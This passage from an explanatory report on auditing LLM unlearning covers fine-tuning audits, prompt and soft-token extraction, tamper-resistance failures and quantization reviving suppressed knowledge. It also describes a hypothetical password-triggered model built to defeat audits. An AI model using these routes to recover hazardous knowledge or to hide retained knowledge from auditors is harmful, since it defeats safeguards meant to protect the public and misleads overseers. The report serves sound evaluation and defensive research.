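When a WMDP question came first, the original model scored 2.2 points below its MMLU score, and the RMU model scored 27 points below its own. Of the three unlearned models, RMU-LAT had the highest MMLU score but the lowest score in every test with a cue. A developer choosing among the three on MMLU alone would have picked the one that was least reliable on prompts related to the forgotten subject.

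RA², the authors' own method, changes where unlearning sends the activations. RMU drives them towards a random point that the later layers never learned to interpret. RA² first collects activations from ordinary retained text and keeps 5,000 of them as reference points, called anchors. For each token of forget text it then finds the few nearest anchors (three, for Zephyr) and pulls the token's activations towards them:

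L = λ_attr L_attr + λ_ret L_ret

L_attr = average over forget tokens of Σ_j α_j (1 − cos(v, r_j))

Here v is the token's list of activations, r_j is one of the nearby anchors, and the weights α_j add up to 1 and are larger for closer anchors. The term 1 − cos(v, r_j) is zero when v and r_j point in the same direction. L_ret keeps the activations for retained text close to those of the original model, much as in RMU. The later layers therefore receive activations resembling those of ordinary text and can still process a harmless question that follows.

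To check that the direction mattered, Ling and colleagues reversed it, pushing activations away from the anchors instead of towards them. The usual pair of tests could not have distinguished the two models, because the reversed version scored 29.5% on hazardous biology and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 29.3% and 56.6% for the original. But on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, the reversed version scored 24.0%, compared with 43.0% for the original.

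RA² reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the RA² version still scored only 50.6% when a WMDP question came first, compared with 73.0% for the original model. The study tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters. There is also no particular reason to expect RA² to resist fine-tuning after open release better than RMU does, since RA² changes weights in only four layers of Zephyr.

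### Which measurements hold up

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) found that the answer format creates a similar ambiguity. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, first posted in October 2025, compares 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After unlearning with NPO and RMU, the model had almost the same multiple-choice score on hazardous biology, 28% and 27%. The team then asked for written answers and used a classifier to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The original model succeeded on 70% of questions, the RMU version on 16% and the NPO version on 2%.

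NPO's low score largely reflects damage to the model's ability to write, rather than more forgetting. It answered one question by repeating "@nate". On tests of following instructions and solving arithmetic problems, it did much worse than its multiple-choice scores would suggest. DPO, which trains the model to decline, showed no clear advantage on MMLU but stayed close to the original model on these written tasks. Evaluators therefore need written answers to both the hazardous and the retained questions.

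Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on a set of facts about fictional authors and 30 comparable models without those facts, so they knew which ones had the knowledge. They defined a metric's faithfulness as the probability that it would score a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They also checked whether a good result survived compression of the weights, and whether the unlearned model relearned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them, which would suggest it had kept some of the knowledge.

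Extraction Strength ranked first overall, with scores of 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.79 for robustness. It measures how little of a memorised answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest. Four metrics based on membership inference scored between 0.81 and 0.93 for faithfulness but only 0.48 to 0.57 for robustness. Word overlap with the correct answer scored 0.79 for faithfulness, so it often failed to separate the two groups. These results come from a single one-billion-parameter model and invented biographies, so they are a better guide to deleting records than to removing virology knowledge.

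Dorna and colleagues also found that their ranking of unlearning methods depended on how they combined the scores. GradDiff had the best score for forgetting, 0.97 out of 1, but came last of eight overall, with 0.009, because it removed knowledge so aggressively that the resulting model did not behave like one that had never seen the data. A buyer should look at the separate scores before relying on a published ranking.

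### What a retain set should contain

The best retain set for a particular user starts from that user's work. The examples below are suggestions for three settings.

| Setting | Tasks from the intended use | Adjacent subjects | Harmless questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Summarising notes, checking drug interactions | Infectious disease, vaccines, toxins used as medicines | A routine dosing question in a record that mentions a dangerous pathogen |
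| Laboratory | Interpreting results, planning routine analyses | Immunology, virus evolution, biosafety rules | A basic biology question inside a biosafety assessment |
| Security team | Sorting alerts, explaining software updates | Protocol weaknesses, memory errors, intrusion detection | A question about log files after a malware report |

The tasks should appear in roughly the proportions in which staff perform them, with extra questions on rare tasks where a mistake would be serious. The adjacent subjects need more thought, because the choice of subjects can flatter the results. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that researchers often build forget and retain sets with little overlap, which makes unlearning look better than it is. Its example of overlap is a question about Botox for migraine, which is ordinary medicine but involves a substance that also matters to bioweapons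 research.

A question's wording, as well as its subject, can put it at risk. Peleg and colleagues included questions that shared only a word with the forgotten topic, such as one about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, and others that shared only the form of a sentence. A model unlearned using RMU and the simpler retain set failed wherever the capitalised word "Challenger" appeared but was unaffected by "challenger". A hospital that tested only by medical specialty could easily miss such a fault.

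Su and colleagues offer a way to look for vulnerable subjects before unlearning begins. They define a damage ratio:

ρ = log(P_e after / P_e before) / log(P_f after / P_f before)

P_e is perplexity on the subject under examination and P_f is perplexity on the forget set. A ρ near 0 means unlearning barely affected the subject, and a ρ above 1 means it damaged the subject more than the target. The team predicted ρ from features such as the similarity of the two sets of text. In one setting, the best predictor explained about 82% of the variation on topics left out of its training. That is accurate enough to decide where to write more questions, but not to skip the test afterwards.

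Many of the questions should require written answers, because clinicians and analysts rarely choose from four options in their work. Specialists can mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable without knowing which model wrote it.

As in the pass rule of Xu and colleagues, the evaluator should fix the tolerable loss in advance, and then require evidence that the true loss is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a very small test will rarely find one. Suppose both versions of the model answer the same n questions. The original alone is right on b of them, and the unlearned version alone is right on c. The estimated loss and its standard error are

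d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The model passes at the 95% level if d + 1.645 SE is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, 100 questions, b = 6 and c = 4, the estimated loss is 2 points but the upper limit is 7.2, so the model fails. With 1,000 questions, b = 60 and c = 40, the estimated loss is the same but the upper limit is 3.6, so the model passes. A set the size of the WMDP++ boundary questions would usually be too small for a 5-point tolerance. Each important group of questions should pass separately, since pooling them would recreate the problem of the 50-subject exam.

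This calculation requires the model from before unlearning, but a hospital that downloads the weights may not have that version. The developer can run the comparison before release, or the hospital can set a minimum score on the tasks it will use the model for, regardless of how much performance the model lost in unlearning.

An unlearned model should be tested on retain questions that its developer has not seen. Peleg and colleagues found that NPO raised one model's score from 27.7% to 76.5% on the retain questions used during unlearning, but lowered its score from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about equally close topics. A developer who tested only the questions used during unlearning would have reported a large improvement. Published sets, including WMDP++, will become less useful in the same way once developers train on them, so a hospital or an outside auditor should keep some questions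 private and replace them from time to time.

Finally, the test should use the version that staff will run. People who download open-weight models often compress them to fit cheaper hardware. In a test on a set of books, Fan and colleagues found that storing each weight in 4 bits cut an RMU model's retained-knowledge score from 59.6 to 25.8. The same compression raised an NPO model's score on supposedly forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3.

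## Fine-tuning audits that tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge

Li and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model and its cybersecurity knowledge returned, but they could not tell whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights or the fine-tuning had taught it again. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published an audit that can distinguish between these two cases.

### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

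The auditor starts with a list of facts that unlearning should have removed. Nobody should be able to work out any of them from the others, so the list can include the dates of two unconnected events but not two wordings of the same fact. The auditor splits the list at random into a training set, T, and a held-out set, V, then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it facts or by making it more likely to use facts it already has. Since the training facts (T) don't help with the held-out facts (V), teaching cannot explain a better score on V. Suppose an auditor trains the model on several hundred dates, including the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), and the model can then also date the release of Pac-Man (1980), which was held out. The Pac-Man date must already have been in the weights. The model recovered it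 because the unlearning method had suppressed all the dates in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for some of them undid it for the rest.

Researchers had previously counted how many fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline. If the knowledge returns after 200 steps, nobody can say whether that is fast enough to prove it was never removed. They also point out that the classifiers Li and colleagues trained on RMU models' activations can miss information that is in the weights. People have used jailbreaks to extract hazardous answers from RMU models even though the classifiers found almost nothing.

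Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

U* = argmin_U max_A E[ Acc_V( A_T( U(θ) ) ) ]

Here θ is the original weights and U is the unlearning method, which the developer applies to the facts in both T and V. A_T is an attack by someone who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T. Acc_V is accuracy on the held-out facts in V, and E averages over random splits. A good method keeps this accuracy low even under the best possible attack. An auditor can try only some attacks, so apart from sampling error, the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

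The following scores are invented. On four-option questions, the original model gets 85% of V right after fine-tuning on T. The unlearned model gets 30% right before the audit and 70% after it. Since guessing earns 25%, the share of knowledge recovered above chance is

R = (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 75%

From the unlearned model's score before fine-tuning, an auditor would have estimated that only (30 − 25) / 60, or 8%, of the knowledge was left. The auditor also fine-tunes the original model, so that practice with the question format helps both models.

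Deeb and Roger report a simpler figure, the ratio of the two accuracies, which here is 70 / 85, or 82%. That ratio counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge, so in this example a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 29%.

### What Deeb and Roger found

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used four sets of facts. The first contained major events of the twentieth century and their years. The second came from MMLU, and they grouped its subjects so that T and V never shared a category. The third was a reduced version of WMDP. Many WMDP questions rely on the same information, so they filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. The last set paired random names with random birth years, and they first taught the model these pairs by fine-tuning.

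Deeb and Roger compared RMU, GradDiff and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They adjusted each method so the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained questions. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but ran the audit with multiple-choice questions, using 628 facts for T and 157 for V.

RMU and GradDiff lowered the scores considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. After the audit, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the three sets of facts that the model learned in its original training. If the original model scored 80%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 70%, which keeps 83% of the original model's margin above chance. The audit also restored most of the accuracy lost in Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

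Stronger unlearning did not remove the information. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model was nearly useless, with accuracy on retained questions down to 25%, but fine-tuning still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge about historical dates.

The birthdays were an exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and training on wrong answers were below 35%. That is close to complete removal, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are learned more superficially and are easier to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from the original training.

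An audit also needs to be tested on a model known to retain the information it is looking for. Deeb and Roger made such a model by teaching it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then freezing those layers and training the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The unlearned birthdays must still have been in the frozen layers, but the model scored only 35% on them. It scored 82% on the birthdays it was supposed to keep, so the suppression was specific to certain people. Fine-tuning on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised the score on the others to 83%.

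### When the auditor supplies the answer

The audit can wrongly report surviving knowledge if the auditor puts the information into the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a different kind of audit in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. An auditor with the weights can feed the model soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that correspond to no real word, and adjust them until the model produces a chosen text.

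Chen and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The table shows how many soft tokens Llama 2 needed on average before it gave the right answer.

| Version of Llama 2 | Average soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The first row shows that the method works just as well on a model with nothing to forget, so the last two rows alone cannot show that unlearning achieved nothing. Chen and colleagues also got models to produce random strings of characters, which cannot have been in the training data. One soft token was enough for a 150-character string, and ten were enough for more than 400 characters. In each case, the auditor had trained the soft tokens on the same text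 they were meant to reveal.

The audit of Deeb and Roger avoids this because the auditor never trains on the held-out facts. But it depends on T and V being independent, and it can be hard to see when they are not. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in TOFU. Its accuracy also rose significantly on questions it had not seen. Phi-1.5 could not have known anything about these people, so the questions must have shared patterns that helped it guess. For instance, if correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones, a model could learn that from any part of the set.

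The first version of Deeb and Roger's birthday set had a similar fault. It accidentally listed a few names more than once with different birth years, and the audit seemed to recover the information after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the audit could no longer recover most of the information after GradDiff or training on wrong answers.

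Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a forgotten fact may persist through related information the model was allowed to keep. For example, a model that has lost a scientist's nationality may infer it from her university and the language of her papers. An auditor who finds such a fact has shown that it is still available, but not that the unlearning method failed to remove the fact itself.

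A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's essay accompanying the paper, raised another possibility. Removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap so distinctive that a little fine-tuning on the subject would let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. His reply is convincing where the facts are independent, because a gap that lets someone reconstruct an unguessable fact contains that fact in another form.

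Prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that had raised an unlearned model's score on hazardous biology to about 55% by putting a 100-token prefix before every question. With a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens, the prefix can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Recording the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The answers could therefore fit, but the attackers had used fewer than ten questions to find the prefix, so it seems unlikely that it contained them all. However, Feng and colleagues also showed that a prefix developed on a model deliberately overtrained on the exam raised the ordinary version's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

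Their first principle for future evaluations is therefore minimal information injection. Auditors should add as little information as possible and declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much their method could add. In one result they cite, fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its score on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% for the original model. By that standard, this is strong evidence of suppression, because five examples of permitted material can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of other questions.

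Feng and colleagues' second principle, downstream task awareness, is that auditors should test a model in the different ways people will use it. A multiple-choice score can come from the letter the model picks or from the probability it gives to the text of each answer. When they fine-tuned unlearned models, the letter scores largely returned to their original level, but the text scores did not, especially in models unlearned with NPO. The prefix attack reached 53.9% when the model picked letters but only 26.3% when it wrote its own answers.

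### The control that settles it

The best protection against planted information is to run the whole audit on a model that never learned the facts. Any improvement in that model comes from the audit itself. In the invented example, the control's score after fine-tuning replaces the 25% for guessing:

R = (unlearned − control) / (original − control)

If the control ends at 31%, the share recovered is (70 − 31) / (85 − 31), or 72%, which barely changes the conclusion. If it ends at 60%, the share is (70 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 40%, and most of the apparent recovery came from patterns in the questions.

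Deeb and Roger had such a control for the birthdays, because Llama 3 could not have known random pairs of names and years. The control's score of 31.2% is slightly above chance, perhaps because they reported the best result from several settings. A control for real virology is much harder to obtain, because it requires a model of similar size and general ability whose developers kept virology out of the training data, and few such models exist. An easier but partial check would be to write questions in the same style about events after the model's training ended. If fine-tuning on the rest of the set improves the score on these questions, they contain clues to their answers.

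### When the auditor does not search hard enough

An audit can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. This is the more dangerous error before an open release, because the developer may publish the weights based on the mistaken result.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to keep hazardous knowledge inaccessible even after fine-tuning. TAR first applies unlearning much like RMU, then trains the model further to withstand attempts to reverse the unlearning. The developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Another group had reported that a model protected with the RepNoise method still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

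Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, re-examined both claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the RepNoise developers' own model, code and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them at random. They ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the original without RepNoise. With the fixed order, they reproduced the developers' published result.

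TAR failed in the same way when Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' attacks with different random seeds. Results for these defences also changed greatly when the team used another implementation of the fine-tuning software, slightly altered the settings or reworded the test prompt.

A single failed attack is weak evidence that knowledge was removed. If an attack works one time in five, an auditor who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the suppressed knowledge. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and can keep the model from a successful run.

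Deeb and Roger also broke RepNoise by trying a wider range of settings. In a comment on his essay, Roger wrote that TAR fails against LoRA, a very common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights. He expects almost any defence of this type to fail if an attacker varies the method slightly, because blocking one kind of fine-tuning does not block the others.

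Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider body of work. Outsiders have usually undone standard unlearning and safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Developers of tamper-resistant defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from the units, because a step typically processes a batch of examples. At 32 per batch, 10,000 examples are only about 310 steps. This does not explain the gap for TAR, whose reported figure of 5,000 was already in steps. Models with defences that hold up for longer tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

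Roger also describes a model that would defeat his own audit. Its developer would have found a way to make fine-tuning ineffective and trained the model to reveal hazardous facts only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on T would not bring back V, so the model would pass even though the facts were still in its weights. The audit works only because nobody has yet managed to block fine-tuning this well. Deeb and Roger also describe a less exotic case, in which a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some facts might not help recover the others.

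Looking inside the model can catch some of what fine-tuning misses, without adding information to the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge, and that the methods which generalise work somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Here the text of the answers revealed knowledge that the letter scores had missed, while Feng and colleagues saw the reverse after fine-tuning, so auditors need both measures.

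### The Microsoft study and its 84.3%

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study of unlearning by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), tested what someone can extract by prompting alone, without changing the weights. Microsoft Research publicised the study in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

The team taught a small Llama model about the 200 TOFU authors, then made it forget two of them, each covered by 20 questions. They used RMU, NPO, simNPO and AltPO, the last of which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. On a standard statistical test that compares an unlearned model with one never trained on the data, simNPO scored 0.999 out of 1. A second language model then wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten answers and rewrote those that failed. Some prompts claimed authority or assigned the unlearned model a role, and others only rephrased the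 question. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the team counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

RMU had the highest average success rate, 84.3%, and NPO had the lowest, 72.8%. Without unlearning, the rate was 87.5%. The 84.3% is the share of 320 responses (40 questions under eight kinds of prompt) that the judge scored above 0.2, not the share of forgotten facts that the team recovered. It is not comparable with Deeb and Roger's 88%, which is a ratio of exam scores after fine-tuning.

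The threshold is lenient, and the judge made mistakes. A person who checked ten responses without seeing its scores agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

Guessing is a larger concern. The paper's main example is a prompt that got the simNPO model to say that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on information about him might well give the same answer. The success rates need such a model as a control to show how often that happens. If the control had a success rate of 60%, the share recovered above that baseline would be (84.3 − 60) / (87.5 − 60), or 88%, for RMU but only 47% for NPO. If the control's rate were close to zero, nearly all the information would have survived every method.

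Even so, the study is good evidence that a model with a near-perfect score on a standard test can still reveal facts it was meant to forget. Asking directly, in reworded form, succeeded at least 77.5% of the time with every method. The model had learned these facts by fine-tuning, so they may also have been easier to remove than knowledge from its original training.

### Compression can undo unlearning

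Suppressed knowledge can return without anyone attacking the model. In tests by Fan and colleagues, storing an NPO model's weights in 4 bits, a kind of compression called quantization, revived some of what the model had supposedly forgotten. Chen and colleagues list quantization and retraining among the techniques that have recovered forgotten information.

Rounding explains how this can happen. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the nearest available values are 0.20 and 0.25, and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.212 to 0.207. Both versions round to 0.20, so that weight is the same in the compressed original and the compressed unlearned model. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and if rounding removes enough of those changes, the old behaviour returns. Larger changes should survive rounding better but are more likely to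 damage the rest of the model.

Quantization is one of several ordinary modifications that could do this. Others include pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, and merging, which combines the weights of two models into one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against deliberate use of these techniques.

An audit result therefore applies to one set of weights at one level of precision. A developer can reduce the problem by also auditing and publishing the compressed versions that people are likely to use, but those audits won't cover versions that others make later.

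### What failing and passing establish

A model fails when fine-tuning on T raises its score on V well above the control's. One clear failure refutes a claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights. It also refutes a claim that the knowledge would stay suppressed through a given amount of fine-tuning, if the auditor used no more than that amount.

A model can fail the audit even if the developer truthfully reported deleting particular documents, because it may have learned the same fact elsewhere. A model that fails may also never give ordinary users the hazardous answers. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal from the weights is a stricter standard than some applications need.

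The audit also works better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger dropped WMDP questions that ask what a piece of code does, because practising on some of them helps with the rest, and they say a skill like programming is hard to divide into independent parts. Roger thinks the approach could extend to the knowledge that skills rely on, such as the syntax of a programming language. For now, a model could pass an audit of its factual knowledge about hacking tools and still be good at finding flaws in software.

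Passing the audit is limited evidence of removal, even for facts. Suppose the unlearned model in the invented example had scored 27% on 157 held-out questions after the audit. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so its true score could be as high as 34%. The original model scored 85% and guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model could retain as much as 15% of the original's knowledge, measured as score above chance. More questions would narrow that range but would not show what a different attack might recover. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the unlearning method.

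Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from how testing companies certify safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable statement about a model would give the exact version, the kinds of fine-tuning, the number of steps and repeated runs, the facts tested and the control's score. It might say, for example, that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, repeated with 20 random seeds, never raised the score on 1,000 held-out biology facts more than three points above that of a control model trained without those facts. A buyer can combine a safe's rating with an alarm that brings the police within 15 minutes, but someone with a downloaded model can work on it for years, using methods that did not exist when the auditor tested it.

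## Statistical audits of a developer's claim to have deleted data

A fine-tuning audit tests whether a model still holds some knowledge, wherever that knowledge came from. But a former patient who asks a developer to delete their record needs evidence of whether the model would be any different if the developer had never trained it on that record. To test this statistically, auditors compare models that have unlearned some data with models that never had it, and measure how well they can tell the two apart.

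### What (ε, δ)-unlearning promises

Because unlearning and retraining both involve chance, the definition compares probabilities. Let U be the model after training on everything and then unlearning the forget set, and let R be a model trained only on the retained data. An unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R is in S] + δ

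Pr[R is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U is in S] + δ

The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one process than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two processes are identical and the unlearning is exact. With δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 means that no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one process as under the other. An ε of 5 allows a factor of about 148, and an ε of 50 is too large to give any practical guarantee. The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data.

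Some unlearning methods are certified, meaning that their designers have proved a guarantee with a particular ε and δ under stated assumptions. An audit instead looks for evidence that ε must be larger than the developer says.

### From a membership test to a bound on ε

Suppose an auditor has a membership test that flags a model when it appears to have been trained on the forget set. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models flagged by mistake. If S is the set of models the auditor would flag, the first inequality becomes

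TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a TPR of 0.30, an FPR of 0.05 and δ = 0, the lower bound on ε is ln 6, or about 1.79. This refutes a developer's claim of ε = 1, which would allow the auditor to flag at most 0.05 × 2.72, or 13.6%, of the unlearned models. The audit can refute the claim despite missing 70% of the unlearned models because the bound depends on the ratio of the two rates.

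This calculation treats the rates as exact, but an auditor can only estimate them from a limited number of models. A cautious auditor would therefore use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. The table does this with Clopper–Pearson limits, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. In every row, the observed TPR is 0.30 and the observed FPR is 0.05, and each bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

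| Models of each kind | Lower limit on TPR | Upper limit on FPR | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.212 | 0.113 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.272 | 0.065 | 1.42 |

Raw rates can be badly misleading in small audits. If an auditor tested 20 retrained models and happened to flag none, the raw FPR would be zero and the formula would give an infinite ε.

### Which methods failed the audit

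Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a version of this calculation only as a baseline, because with ten runs even an auditor who made no mistakes would get a bound of zero. Their main audit gets more information from each run. The auditor divides the candidate forget data into batches and picks half of them at random. The developer's procedure then trains a model on the retained data plus the chosen batches, and unlearns those batches. If the unlearning worked, the final model should be much the same whichever batches the auditor picked.

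The auditor then guesses which batches were in the training data from the model's confidence on each one, and may abstain on doubtful cases. Random guessing would get half right. The more the average score exceeds that, the higher the bound on ε. Beforehand, the auditor runs the whole procedure many times to learn what confidence to expect.

The study used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and the lines of 300 roles in Shakespeare's plays. On CIFAR-100, it tried a random forget set and one drawn from largely separate categories. The table gives the lower bounds on ε.

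| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating between the last two | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |

Model clipping adds random noise to the weights while keeping them within a fixed size. A second certified method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier saved version of the model and continues training without the forget set. Both methods had small bounds, and the audit did not refute either method's guarantee.

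The Hessian-based update failed most clearly. It also has a proof, but only for convex problems, where the loss has a single valley. Neural networks are not convex, so a developer who cited the proof for this network would have been claiming a guarantee that did not apply. The other three methods come with no stated ε, so the audit had no formal claim to refute, but their large bounds show that they left clear traces of the data. The results also depended heavily on the dataset. Raising the loss on the forget set was almost undetectable on Shakespeare but very easy to detect on CIFAR-100.

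All the models were tiny. The image classifier was a small network with about 55% accuracy. The Shakespeare model had 825,220 parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter language model is more than 8,000 times as large. Rewind-to-delete also passed under unusually easy conditions. Its proof requires processing the whole dataset at every step, and the network trained that way reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it had learned little that it would need to forget.

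Scaling up the audit would take a great deal of computation. The tests of the uncertified methods used 50 calibration runs and 10 evaluation runs, each with its own training and unlearning, whereas developers use approximate unlearning to avoid retraining even once. The audit also tests a procedure by repeating it, which an outsider with only one published set of weights cannot do.

### Why a low bound does not prove deletion

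The audit gives a lower bound on ε, and the true value may be far higher. The bound for model clipping stayed near zero even when its designers' formula allowed an ε of 100,000, a value that guarantees nothing. Either the method deletes data much better than has been proved, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues investigated the gap using simple convex problems, which are easier to analyse. For two mechanisms certified at ε = 5, the baseline audit gave bounds of 0.29 and 1.45. Even with 200,000 test runs, its bound could not exceed about 10.2, because no finite number of runs can show that the FPR is exactly zero. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the auditor's limitations.

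An audit can also test for the wrong kind of trace. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) compares several audits and finds that each misses at least one kind of leak. In one case, a model revealed a secret whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. The developer correctly unlearned one document containing the trigger, but a single prompt could still recover the secret word for word because other documents with the trigger remained in the retain set.

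Models that pass one unlearning test often fail a stronger one. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* describes a stricter membership test for language models, which still detects unlearned texts with very high confidence. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* reports that many methods for removing a whole category from a classifier pass the standard tests but leave subtle traces of the category.

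### Google's kernel tests and the number of samples

An auditor who can only query a model has to compare samples of its outputs. A two-sample test checks whether the outputs of two models differ by more than chance would explain. Common versions detect broad shifts well but can miss a rare difference, such as an unusual answer that appears only after one exact prompt. Finding such differences can take a very large number of samples.

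Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, address this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. They use it to estimate how much more likely each output is under one model than under the other. From those estimates they calculate several measures of difference, including the hockey-stick divergence:

HS_γ(P‖Q) = the largest value of P(S) − γ Q(S) over all sets of outputs S

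P and Q are the two models' output distributions. If γ = e^ε, the (ε, δ) condition holds for outputs exactly when this divergence is at most δ in both directions. An auditor can therefore choose how much difference to tolerate and test whether the models exceed it.

The auditor tests whether a measured divergence could be due to chance by pooling the samples, shuffling their model labels many times, and recalculating the divergence after each shuffle. This controls the rate of false alarms at any sample size. Larger samples make the test less likely to miss a real difference, but the theoretical guarantee improves slowly. Even in the most favourable case the guarantee covers, halving the smallest difference the test is guaranteed to detect can require 64 times as many samples.

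Ribero (2026) reports in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that the new test detected a flawed privacy mechanism with a few thousand samples, while an earlier tool needed millions. This was a privacy audit, so it does not show how many samples an audit of an unlearned language model would need.

Greater sensitivity makes another problem worse. Two models retrained on the same permitted data can differ simply because their developers used different batch sizes, and a two-sample test will flag that harmless difference as a failure to forget. Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a relative test that also uses the original model, O. The unlearned model fails if

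D(U, O) < D(U, R)

where D is the chosen measure of difference. In other words, it fails if it is closer to the model that had the data than to the one that never did.

The relative test correctly passed models retrained from scratch, which the two-sample test had flagged. Training on random labels was the only approximate method that passed. Fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed, though Ribero cautions that the team used simplified versions of them. Passing is a fairly low standard, because a model slightly more than halfway to the retrained one would pass while keeping much of the data's influence. The test also needs a retrained model for comparison, which a developer of a large model is unlikely to have.

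### When the developer may be lying

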